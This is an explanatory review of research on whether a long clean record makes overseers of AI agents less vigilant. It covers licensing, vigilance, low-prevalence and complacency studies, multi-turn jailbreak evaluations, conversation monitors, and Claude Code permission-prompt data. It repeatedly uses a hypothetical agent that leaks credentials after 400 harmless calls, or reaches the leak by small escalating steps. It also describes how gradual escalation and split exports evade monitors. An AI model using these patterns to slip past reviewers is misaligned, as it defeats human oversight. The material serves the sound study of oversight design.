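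Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *Moral contamination*, found no sign that a good history makes people more lenient toward a bad act. They had expected that a halo effect might soften judgments of bad acts, much as people think better of a poem when they believe a famous poet wrote it. Their 206 participants read about a young child who runs into a man named Leonard on the street. In one version, Leonard angrily shoves the child to the ground, breaking the child's arm, and in the other, the child bounces off him and falls. Some participants learned that Leonard volunteered at a homeless shelter, some that he was a serial rapist, and some learned nothing about his past.

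Leonard's past had no significant effect on how immoral participants thought the act was or how much they blamed him for the injury. On a combined measure of culpability, the effect was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.38. That range includes small effects, but none close to the size of the one in the Peking experiments. However, participants who read about the deliberate shove gave an average blame rating of 6.64 out of 7. With almost everyone near the top of the scale, a modest difference could have been hard to detect.

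Leonard's record did change what participants expected him to do next. They put the chance that he would deliberately push another child at 60% if he was a volunteer, 79% if they knew nothing about him and 87% if he was a rapist. An overseer could therefore call a leak a serious violation and still keep the agent running, believing the leak was a one-off.

Several differences might explain why the two teams disagree. Breaking a child's arm is worse than stealing game accounts, and raising a large sum for earthquake victims is more impressive than volunteering at a shelter. Ran and colleagues' score also included items about Li as a person, but they found the same pattern when they analyzed the items about the hacking separately.

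Participants in the Peking experiments may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. A reader who sees a charity campaign described before a theft may assume that the campaign should affect their judgment. Students in the comparison group read only about the theft, with no neutral fact in place of the campaign. Protzko and Schooler checked for this kind of guessing when they studied how people judge a good act by a bad person. They told half of their 1,500 participants that a computer had picked the background fact at random. *Moral contamination* reports that this made no difference, and that people gave a bad person slightly less credit for the good act either way (d = 0.19). Ran and colleagues took no such precaution, so their figures of 1.27 and 1.41 may overstate how much leniency a good record would produce in ordinary life.

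### People who excuse themselves

The much larger literature on self-licensing concerns whether people behave worse after behaving well. It offers little direct evidence about overseers, and its track record gives some reason for caution. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated a well-known experiment from 2001. In the original, people who had just been able to choose an outstanding female or Black job candidate became more willing to say that another job suited men or White people better. The new study, with 932 participants, found almost no effect for race (d of 0.02 to 0.08) and an effect in the opposite direction for gender.

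Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they estimated a self-licensing effect of 0.51 standard deviations when other people could see participants' choices and −0.01 when nobody could. They conclude that self-licensing depends on reputation. If so, people seem to expect observers to be more lenient toward someone with a good record, but Merritt and colleagues warn that people may overestimate this leniency.

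There appears to be no comparable pooled estimate for observers. Ran and colleagues based the sample size of their first experiment on an estimate of 0.31 from research on self-licensing, less than a quarter of the effect they then found. The size of the effect will remain uncertain until researchers repeat the observer studies in large preregistered samples.

### Why one bad act can outweigh many good ones

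A good record may not protect someone who later behaves badly, because people treat bad acts as more revealing than good ones. Skowronski and Carlston (1989), in *Negativity and Extremity Biases in Impression Formation*, attributed this to bad acts being more diagnostic, meaning that they better distinguish one kind of person from another. Honest people rarely steal, but dishonest people behave honestly much of the time, so a theft reveals much more about character than an honest act does.

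Suppose a dishonest clerk steals at 20% of opportunities and an honest one at 1%. One theft multiplies the odds that the clerk is dishonest by 20, while each opportunity passed up multiplies the odds of honesty by only 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, so it takes about 14 passed-up opportunities to balance one theft.

An act's rarity seems to matter more than its badness. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) point to earlier findings that people see immoral acts as rarer than moral ones and change their impressions more in response to them. When judging ability, people instead see competent acts as rarer than incompetent ones, and change their impressions more in response to the competent acts. So an engineer who sees the credential leak as a blunder might let months of skilled work outweigh it, while one who sees it as theft might discount the same work.

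Good acts also have more possible explanations than bad ones. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* reviews why it is easier to lower a favorable impression than to raise an unfavorable one, and notes that a person may help others because society expects it or to manipulate them. This is a commonsense version of the problem with the patient agent.

Klein and O'Brien (2016) tested how much evidence people need before they think someone has changed. *The moral tipping point*, a press release from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, describes their experiment about an office worker named Barbara. She sometimes held doors for colleagues and paid them compliments, and at other times cut in line or spread gossip. Participants imagined her behavior changing for the better or for the worse, and the researchers recorded how many weeks the change had to last before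 participants thought her character had changed. Participants saw a decline after a few bad acts but needed many good acts to see an improvement.

In an experiment in *Focusing on the positive or the negative*, participants dealt with three agents in a learning task, one of which got worse over time and one of which improved. People who define themselves largely through their relationships initially lowered their opinion of the worsening agent less than more independent people did. An overseer who values a working relationship may show the same early tolerance, though the experiment measured opinions of moral character, not whether participants flagged violations.

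The order of good and bad acts matters as well. In *Principles of moral accounting*, Johnson and Ahn (2021) ran nine studies on how people weigh the two together. In their running example, someone who litters and then picks up the same amount of trash has done no net harm, but people still assign some blame. Picking up twice as much reduces the blame only a little more. People also judge someone more harshly for picking up trash first and littering afterwards than for doing the same things in the reverse order, probably because a good act after a bad one looks like remorse.

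These findings are consistent with Effron and Monin's. A person who litters after picking up trash may be judged more harshly than one who litters and then makes amends, but less harshly than one who only litters. Judgments of character can also differ from judgments of acts. Protzko and Schooler cite a finding that people consider it worse to punch someone than to mutter a racial slur in private, but think the person who mutters the slur is the worse person. So the engineer could quickly lose trust in the agent and still misjudge the leak, or judge the leak correctly and still trust the agent.

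### Conditions for leniency and harshness

People are most likely to be lenient when an act has a plausible innocent explanation that fits the record. Call 401 could easily be such an act, since an upload to an unfamiliar address might be part of diagnosing the payment service. Good deeds may also lead people to judge a plainly wrong act less harshly, if the deeds come from another domain and the harm is moderate. The evidence for this second kind of leniency is more mixed, given Protzko and Schooler's findings.

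A record of good behavior offers little protection when the bad act is blatant and contradicts what the actor was known for. For example, a reputation for guarding passwords would do little to protect an agent that openly published them. A good record may even hurt the actor if it had also boasted of its virtue, or if observers take the act as a sign of what it was like all along.

Most of these experiments, however, described only one or a few good deeds, while an agent's record may contain hundreds of acts. Johnson and Ahn's result suggests that extra good behavior soon stops increasing forgiveness, but they varied how much good a person did after a harm, not how many times the person had behaved well before it. The calculation for the clerk suggests the opposite. If 14 opportunities handled honestly balance one theft, 400 should far outweigh it, unless the clerk had been waiting for something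 worth stealing.

The agent's 400 calls were also harmless rather than good, whereas Li raised money for earthquake victims and the executive fought for minority recruitment. Searching a code base and reading logs would hardly earn moral credits. The calls could still serve as credentials, because an engineer who has watched 30 legitimate network requests has some reason to interpret the next one as legitimate too.

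## Do people miss a violation more often after a long run without one?

An engineer has to notice the leak at call 401 before excusing it, and 400 harmless calls may make noticing less likely. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since the 1940s, in radar monitoring, luggage X-ray screening and automated cockpits. People tend to miss more as a watch goes on, when targets are rare, and when they have other work to do while an automated system runs steadily. Only the last case gives them something like a particular actor's record to rely on, because people watching a clock hand or screening strangers' suitcases aren't judging the same actor repeatedly.

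### Detection over a long watch

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* says that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

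In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, participants spent two hours watching a hand move around a dial in regular steps and pressed a button whenever it jumped twice as far. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives the rate as about 12 double jumps per half-hour, or about one step in 150 at one step a second.

Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, later studies found that this vigilance decrement is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes.

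Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research by Klein and Feltmate (2025). Urging participants to pay special attention had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about whether watchers lose sensitivity or raise their threshold. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that the threshold rises, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a different clock task, found a loss of sensitivity. Swets reviewed the experiments of the 1970s and found that the threshold almost always rose, and that sensitivity fell only sometimes, by about 20%. See and colleagues (1995) combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, with an average standardized effect of 0.71, so the loss looked much more common than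 Swets had thought.

Some of that loss may be an artifact, because watchers in these tasks often raise too few false alarms for researchers to tell a stricter threshold from poorer sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment that Thomson and colleagues designed to avoid this problem. Participants watched a series of words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, the series also included names of animals without four legs, which tempted participants into more false alarms. When the researchers compared only responses to the four-legged animals and to these lures, the threshold for responding rose over time but sensitivity did not fall.

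Watchers may also stop looking for a while. During such a lapse they catch nothing and raise no false alarms, like the reviewer who left three of every eight acts unread. When researchers reanalyzed one large set of vigilance data to allow for lapses, they found evidence for lapses in place of the earlier evidence for a loss of sensitivity.

The rise in threshold is the better-supported finding. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reached the same conclusion for a task that demands continuous responses. But Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in all tasks. In experiments from the 1970s, Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell when items arrived quickly and participants had to compare each with a standard held in memory, such as the normal loudness of a tone.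 It did not fall when items arrived slowly, or when participants had everything they needed for the comparison in front of them.

### How much of the decline is due to time?

Watchers may raise their threshold because they learn how rare signals are. Many expect signals too often at first. As they discover the true rate, they respond less often and catch fewer signals. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that supported this explanation. It also fits a finding in *Vigilance and Target Detection* that people who first practice with frequent signals later detect more than people who first practice with rare ones, whatever the rate in the later test.

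Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed participants a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report whether one was slightly larger than the rest. Depending on the group, between 2% and 36% of the rows contained a larger disk, the target. When targets were rarer, participants caught a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. Their threshold for reporting a target also rose as the session went on, especially when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not change.

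Learning the rate can't be the whole explanation, though. A watcher learns nothing from a telephone call about how rare double jumps are, but the call restored performance. Detection can also decline when targets are fairly common. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images and responded to any that stayed on the screen for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. They caught fewer of these targets as time went on, even though 10% to 20% of the images were targets.

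### Rare targets

In a vigilance task, the signal may disappear before the watcher looks back. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed that people also miss rare targets in pictures they can study for as long as they like, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rare, with nothing else changed, can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

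Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which 1% to 30% of the pictures contained a target and searches in which 40% to 60% did. The threshold was higher when targets were rare, by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). These are standard deviations of results across participants, not the units in which signal detection theory measures a threshold. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which was not significant. Professionals shifted their threshold about as much as novices did.

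The average may be somewhat too high. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. The team could also get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Even so, the team predicts that nearly all future studies will find a shift in the same direction.

*How one block of trials influences the next* describes the low-prevalence effect as largely, but not entirely, a shift in the threshold of evidence people demand, because they also give up sooner when targets are rare. They may then never look at the part of the picture that contains the target. Habit may also play a part, since a person who has answered "nothing there" fifty times can give the same answer again before thinking. Caruso and colleagues cite evidence that making people wait before they answer reduces the shift.

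### Radiologists and airport screeners

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on radiologists doing their normal work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the screening workload of a hospital practice with 14 radiologists. Cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers.

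The practice missed 30% of the cancers during normal work, while the six radiologists missed 12% in the laboratory. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers the practice had missed, and at least one found each of the other 8. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These rates give a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. If only the threshold had changed, false alarms would have dropped to about 10%, so the radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic. But the figures come from only 50 cancers, and the clinic rates combine the decisions of 14 people.

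The radiologists' threshold rose far less than the change in prevalence alone would justify. Suppose a radiologist had the laboratory d′ of 1.8 and adjusted fully to a drop in prevalence from 50% to 1%, while giving misses and false alarms the same relative weight as before. That radiologist would catch only about 8% of the cancers. The actual radiologists caught 70%, perhaps because a miss in the clinic, unlike one in the laboratory, could lead to a patient's death.

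Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence, but argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, which would have made them miss fewer cancers there, not more. The researchers could not have run both halves of the study in the clinic, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening cases had cancer.

Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Only the fourth set contained many threats. The screeners detected threats better in that set than in the first three, although they had been working longer, so tiredness alone doesn't explain their earlier misses. The improvement carried over to the fifth set, in which threats were rare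 again. Planting test violations among real work relies on the same idea.

An overseer who is good at catching common kinds of violation may be poor at catching a rare kind. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game with 78 types of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who regularly catches an agent deleting the wrong files might still miss its first credential leak.

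### Reliable automation

Automation researchers call it "complacency" when people check a system too little because it seems to work well. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people operated a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

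The routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were much worse than the others at catching the routine's failures. Both groups had worked for the same time, so time alone can't explain the difference.

Participants seem to have paid less attention to a system that behaved consistently. But the constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor, so the comparison doesn't show that participants would have checked a system with a good record less than one with a poor record.

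Other experiments have varied the system's reliability. In one cited by *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the job by hand. This looks more like an effect of the system's record, but the rarity of failures could also explain it, because a more reliable system gives people fewer failures to find.

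Catch rates alone can't show whether participants became less sensitive to failures or raised their threshold for reporting them. More likely, they missed failures because they weren't looking. In a second experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants who had only the monitoring task detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how the automation's reliability varied. A good record would presumably have made them trust the automation just as much, but they had nothing else to attend to. The danger is therefore greatest for overseers with other work to do, as many people have while they approve an AI agent's actions.

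People may also fail to look because they are daydreaming. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that people's minds did not wander more when they supervised reliable automation, but the experiment had only 16 participants and could have missed a modest difference.

According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both experts and novices become complacent about automation, and simple practice does not prevent it. Real systems fail far less often than those in most experiments. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that people who work with systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

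Someone who has seen a long run without a violation may be right to spend most of their attention elsewhere. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as monitoring less than the situation calls for, with worse performance as a result. A missed failure alone therefore doesn't prove complacency, and a falling catch rate doesn't prove carelessness.

### When rarity makes people flag more

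Rarity can also have the opposite effect, leading people to broaden what they count as an instance. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed participants a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Similarly, as threatening faces became rarer, participants judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the harmless ones. Warning participants about the effect or paying them to resist it did not eliminate it.

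This is prevalence-induced concept change. The participants' threshold fell as violations became rarer, while in the low-prevalence effect it rises.

Feedback explains much of the difference. According to Caruso and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues found that in judgments of single items like the dots, participants' threshold for saying "yes" fell if they never learned whether they were right, but rose if they found out after every answer. Repeatedly learning that "no" was correct teaches participants that targets are rare. Someone who has said "no" a hundred times in a row without feedback may start to wonder whether they are missing something, and widen their idea of what counts as a target.

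Feedback matters in searches too. In the combined studies, the threshold rose significantly more with feedback on every answer than with none. But removing feedback seldom reverses the effect in practical tasks. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested whether experts and novices would show both effects when looking for cancerous blood cells. According to Caruso and colleagues' summary, both groups raised their threshold with feedback, but neither shifted it significantly without feedback. An experiment on spotting road hazards gave a similar result. Concept change is therefore better established for judgments of single, ambiguous items than for searches.

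The kind of violation matters as well. A gun in a suitcase is easy to classify once a screener sees it, so most of the difficulty lies in finding it. With a research proposal, reviewers can see what is being proposed but must decide whether it counts as a violation. People often make that decision by comparison with what they have seen recently, so if the worst proposals disappear, they may start to judge mildly questionable ones as violations.

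One overseer can therefore make both errors at once. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 of an agent's acts, including 50 clear leaks and 100 harmless but borderline uploads. At first the reviewer reads everything, catches every leak and flags 10 of the borderline uploads. Later, leaks fall to 2 in 1,000. The reviewer now reads only 60% of the acts but is stricter about uploads, flagging 30% of the borderline ones they read. The catch rate for leaks drops from 100% to 60%, while the number of borderline uploads flagged rises from 10 to 18. A manager who looked only at the borderline uploads might think the reviewer had become more vigilant.

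Overseers in real jobs usually hear more about their false alarms than their misses. An engineer who blocks a harmless upload soon hears about it from annoyed colleagues, but may never learn of a leak that went through. This could raise the engineer's threshold for blocking uploads, even if nobody intends it. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram-screening experiment in which researchers instead gave participants feedback that exaggerated their misses. The participants became too ready to report cancers, even though cancers were still rare.

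## Is a violation reached by small steps harder to catch?

The leak in call 401 followed 400 calls that contained nothing like it. The agent could also have reached the same leak gradually, by sending an error log to one of the company's own servers, then a longer log to the outside bug tracker, then a log with configuration settings to a new address, and finally the credentials. An engineer who compared each upload with the previous one would have seen only a small change each time. There are good logical reasons to expect overseers to miss such a gradual change, but the experimental evidence that people do so is weaker than it looked a few years ago.

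### Comparing an act with the last one accepted

An overseer can judge an act against a fixed standard, such as a written limit, or against the last act they accepted. A sudden violation stands out about equally either way, because the acts before it were harmless. But when someone reaches a violation by small steps, an overseer who compares each act with the last accepted one is using a reference that drifts toward the violation.

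Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, used a series of numbers that illustrates the problem. Participants saw pictures of a jar that always held about $10 in pennies. Each picture came with an estimate of the amount, and participants were supposed to reject any estimate that was off by more than 10%. In one condition the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round:

| Round | Estimate | Change from the previous estimate | Error compared with the true amount |
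|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.01 | – | 0% |
| 2 | $10.37 | 3.6% | 4% |
| 3 | $10.84 | 4.5% | 8% |
| 4 | $11.21 | 3.4% | 12% |
| 7 | $12.44 | 3.7% | 24% |
| 11 | $14.02 | 3.2% | 40% |

An overseer who objected only to jumps of more than 10% from the last accepted estimate would accept the whole series. One who knew the true amounts would reject every estimate from round 4 on. Both would reject a sudden jump from $9.99 to $14.02.

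Suppose each act is worse than the one before by an amount d, and the overseer flags an act only if it is worse than the previous one by at least k. If d is less than k, the overseer flags nothing, even though the total change after n steps is n × d, which can grow without limit.

A violation made up of many small acts can still get past a fixed limit on each act. Suppose a company lets an agent export up to 100 customer records at a time, and the agent exports 50 records in each of 40 calls. Every call is within the limit, but the agent has taken 2,000 records. To catch this, the overseer has to limit the running total, which requires keeping track of past exports.

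Overseers who compare acts with recent ones can become stricter as well as more lenient. Once serious violations become rare, they may start to flag milder acts, as in the experiments with blue dots and research proposals.

### The penny-jar experiments

Gino and Bazerman compared this slide with a sudden change. In the sudden condition, the first ten estimates were accurate and the eleventh jumped to about $14. From round 11 to round 16, both groups judged the same estimates, all of them about 40% too high. Participants who had been through the slide rejected fewer of them in all four experiments:

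| Experiment | Participants | Catch rate after a slide | Catch rate after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: paid for approving | 76 | 48% | 76% |
| 2: paid for approving (rounds 11 and 12 only) | 74 | 57% | 88% |
| 3: paid for approving | 73 | 44% | 68% |
| 3: fixed pay | 75 | 69% | 84% |
| 4: paid for correct verdicts | 65 | 81% | 97% |

The payments in the first experiment imitated those of an auditor paid by the client. Participants earned 4% of every estimate they approved and nothing for a rejection. A computer checked 10% of the rounds at random and fined participants $5 if they had approved an estimate outside the limit. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents against an expected fine of 50 cents, so participants could gain slightly by approving estimates they knew were wrong.

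The later experiments tested whether participants had noticed the inflation and approved it anyway. The gap remained when participants had nothing to gain from approving, and even when they earned a dollar for each correct verdict. In the second experiment, participants also estimated the last four jars themselves and received money only if they came within 10% of the truth. Those who had seen the gradual inflation gave an average of $11.14, and the other group $10.23. The first group seem to have started seeing more money in the jar, though still well below $14.

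In their third experiment, Gino and Bazerman looked for indirect signs of what participants were thinking about. Participants decided faster when the violation was reached by small steps (5.6 seconds) than when it came as a sudden jump (7.4 seconds). They also produced fewer words such as "fraud" and "cheat" when completing word fragments afterwards. Gino and Bazerman concluded that part of the effect happened without participants' awareness, but left open whether participants failed to notice the change or failed to see it as wrong. The reaction times are weak evidence for either, since surprise at a sudden jump would also slow people down.

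None of these results now deserves much confidence. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers report where the data in their joint papers came from, Bazerman wrote that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original results. He added that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he himself never had access to the raw data. The statement doesn't include an effect size, so the replication may have found a smaller effect or none.

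Even if the results had held up, they would not show that a clean record lowers vigilance. The participants who saw a clean record of ten accurate estimates before the sudden jump caught more violations, but those ten rounds also taught them what $10 in pennies looks like. The other group saw seven estimates beyond the 10% limit before round 11, and nobody told them the true amounts, so they may have learned the wrong value. To measure the effect of the record, the researchers would have needed a third group that judged the $14 estimates with no history.

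How often overseers face gradual escalation depends on whether wrongdoers tend to work up to serious violations, and experiments disagree about that too. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which people cheated at twice the rate when opportunities to cheat started small and grew. But in the four experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, people were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when the chance came directly than when they had already committed minor ones. Overseers therefore can't count on seeing minor violations before a major one.

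### Refusals in long conversations

A chatbot that is supposed to refuse harmful requests acts as an overseer of its user, and researchers have measured how well it keeps refusing as a conversation goes on. In most of these studies the user pursues a harmful aim from the start, so the studies test whether the chatbot still refuses when the user persists or escalates, not whether it becomes less vigilant after the user has behaved well.

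Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Each model received two harmful requests, one for medical guidance that should come from a professional and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a separate classifier labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

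Across the six combinations of model and request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. The share fell to 38% to 61% by the sixth reply and 15% to 44% by the 51st, so most of the drop came early. The figures for the sixth reply are especially reliable because the researchers generated two versions of every message, followed all 2,048 resulting paths, and repeated this ten times. For the longest conversations, they sampled 2,500 paths for each combination.

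A persistent user's extra chances can't alone explain the decline. If a model gave a safe reply 90% of the time regardless of what came before, a user would have a 47% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply in six attempts, but the share of safe replies would stay at 90% throughout the conversation. In the experiment that share fell, so something about the later stages made a safe reply less likely.

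After the first 30 to 40 messages, the classifier rated about half or more of the user's messages safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis think earlier concessions may have made further ones more likely, since unsafe replies stayed in the transcript and the conversation continued after them. This resembles judging each act against the last one accepted. But a message that looks innocent can still pursue the original aim, and the experiment did not vary length, repetition and earlier concessions separately.

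Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMT*, found a similar decline in 17 models that handle both images and text. They built dialogues of two, four, six and eight exchanges from 2,000 harmful requests. All 17 models gave harmful responses more often in eight-exchange dialogues than to a single request. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 15% for a single request to 36% with two exchanges and 51% with eight. For every model, at least three-fifths of the increase was already present with four exchanges, and five models gave slightly fewer harmful responses with six exchanges than with four.

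Zhu and colleagues suggest that models lose track of their safety rules as a dialogue continues, that a dialogue can split a harmful request into parts that look innocent, and that models keep cooperating once they have started. They also report that attacks succeeded less often when the harmful intent appeared early. This is their closest result to a clean-record effect, but the dialogues differed in many other ways.

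One of those differences is that other language models wrote the dialogues, and the researchers edited out refusals to keep the conversations risky. A tested model therefore read a history in which the assistant had already been cooperating, regardless of what the model itself would have done. The harmful-response rates also include some fairly mild failures, such as giving financial advice without saying it wasn't professional advice.

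### One message at a time or the whole conversation?

If chatbots become less reliable as a conversation grows, a separate monitor might catch violations they miss. Its designers have to decide how much of the conversation it should read. If it reads each message alone, it can't compare that message with the last accepted one, so a series of small steps can't shift its standard for what is acceptable. But it also can't detect a harmful aim that is apparent only from several messages together.

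Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested this choice with GradSafe, a detector that uses a model's gradient, the direction in which training on a text would change the model's internal parameters. GradSafe calculates the gradient for a user's message followed by an agreeing reply such as "Sure". Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe treats a close match with their typical gradient as a warning sign.

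The researchers applied the detector to single messages, to short runs of consecutive messages, and to all of a user's messages joined together. When it read separate pieces, the highest score counted for the whole conversation. The table gives the chance that a random attack scored higher than a random harmless conversation, so 50% is no better than guessing:

| Model and type of attack | Single messages | Three messages at a time | All messages together |
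|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, attacks written by people | 81% | 76% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, successful automated escalation | 50% | 31% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, attacks written by people | 56% | 57% | 59% |

On Llama, more context made the detector worse at recognizing human-written attacks. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it caught 51% of them from single messages but only 32% from the whole conversation. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which the harmless messages pull the combined gradient away from the typical harmful one. The gap was wider in conversations with seven or more user messages.

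But reading single messages did not help against gradual escalation. The detector could not tell successful escalations from ordinary conversations when it read one message at a time, and when it read more context, it rated the escalations as safer. It read only the user's messages, and in these attacks the harmful content tended to appear first in the chatbot's reply. On Qwen, reading the whole conversation worked slightly better than reading single messages, but every version performed close to chance, so the advantage of short inputs may be specific to Llama.

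The false alarm rate also depended heavily on which harmless conversations were used for comparison. At the same threshold, the monitor flagged 9% of harmless dialogues written by a language model but 91% of real ones, which would have made it useless in practice.

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) addresses how to set a threshold for conversations of varying length, since every additional turn is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless turn, it would halt about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations. Conf-Guard rescores the conversation after each turn and halts it if the score crosses a fixed threshold, which the designers choose by testing it on complete malicious conversations.

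The designers first decide what share of attacks, γ, they want to stop before the user sees an unsafe reply. They then test on n malicious conversations and choose the least strict threshold that stops at least (n + 1) × γ of them in time. For 60 conversations and a target of 90%, that means at least 55. The method then guarantees at least a 90% chance of stopping a new attack in time, if the attack comes from the same mix of attacks as the test conversations. When Zhang and colleagues used attack strategies missing from the test set, the method still met the target in most but not all cases.

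The guarantee covers only attacks, so a monitor could satisfy it by halting every conversation. A monitor's usefulness therefore depends on how well its scores separate attacks from harmless conversations. Conf-Guard improves this separation by combining a classifier's output with a measure of how far the current turn lies from a fixed collection of harmless turns. Neither the threshold nor the collection changes during a conversation, so gradual escalation can't shift them.

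Conversation history contributed little to this improvement and often made detection worse. Zhang and colleagues tested one small classifier, Llama Guard 3, with and without the earlier turns, setting the false-alarm rate at 5% of harmless conversations. When the classifier judged the chatbot's replies, adding history made it miss more attacks on five of six datasets. The share missed rose from 23% to 61% on one of these five, and fell from 41% to 37% on the sixth dataset. When the classifier had to decide before the chatbot replied, history made it worse on four of the six. History makes the input longer as well as adding information about the user's earlier conduct, so a larger classifier might cope better.

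Earlier turns may be more useful if the monitor uses them to infer the user's goal. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to read a whole dialogue, infer the harmful request behind it and remind the chatbot of the relevant safety rule. This made most of the chatbots they tested safer, and worked better than an existing monitor trained on single exchanges. But part of the benefit may have come from the reminders, and the small model had trained on dialogues from the same collection as the test dialogues. Some chatbots also became too cautious.

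## Do people supervising AI agents check less as the agent keeps doing well?

Many coding agents ask their user to allow or refuse a command before they run anything that could do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The agent's good record could have caused this decline, but so could tiredness, habit or the rarity of dangerous commands.

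### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the experiment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous.

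Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, the monitor that can approve or block Claude Code's actions in the user's place. The monitor blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), while the testers stopped 143. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. The monitor's catch rate stayed flat regardless of session length, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognize.

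The decline during sessions explains few of the misses. If the testers had kept catching 17% of the commands, as they did early on, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143 and still missed 874. Their catch rate was already low at the start, perhaps because earlier work with coding agents had given them a habit of approving prompts, or because they saw little reason for care when none of their own code was at risk.

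Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw the prompt late may have differed from those who saw it early. Random placement wouldn't fully prevent this, because only long sessions can contain a fifty-first prompt, and people who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts. Some of the drop from 17% to 5% could therefore come from comparing careful testers with hasty ones.

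Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers saw the dangerous command after 50 prompts. Given the overall rate of 13.6%, there were at most about 300, if testers in the middle of a session did no better than those at the start. With 300 testers, the true rate for this group would probably lie between 3% and 8%. With 60, it could be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

Without knowing how often the testers refused harmless prompts, we can't tell whether they read less, became less able to recognize danger, or demanded more evidence before refusing. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts that often, they were hardly distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones by late in a session.

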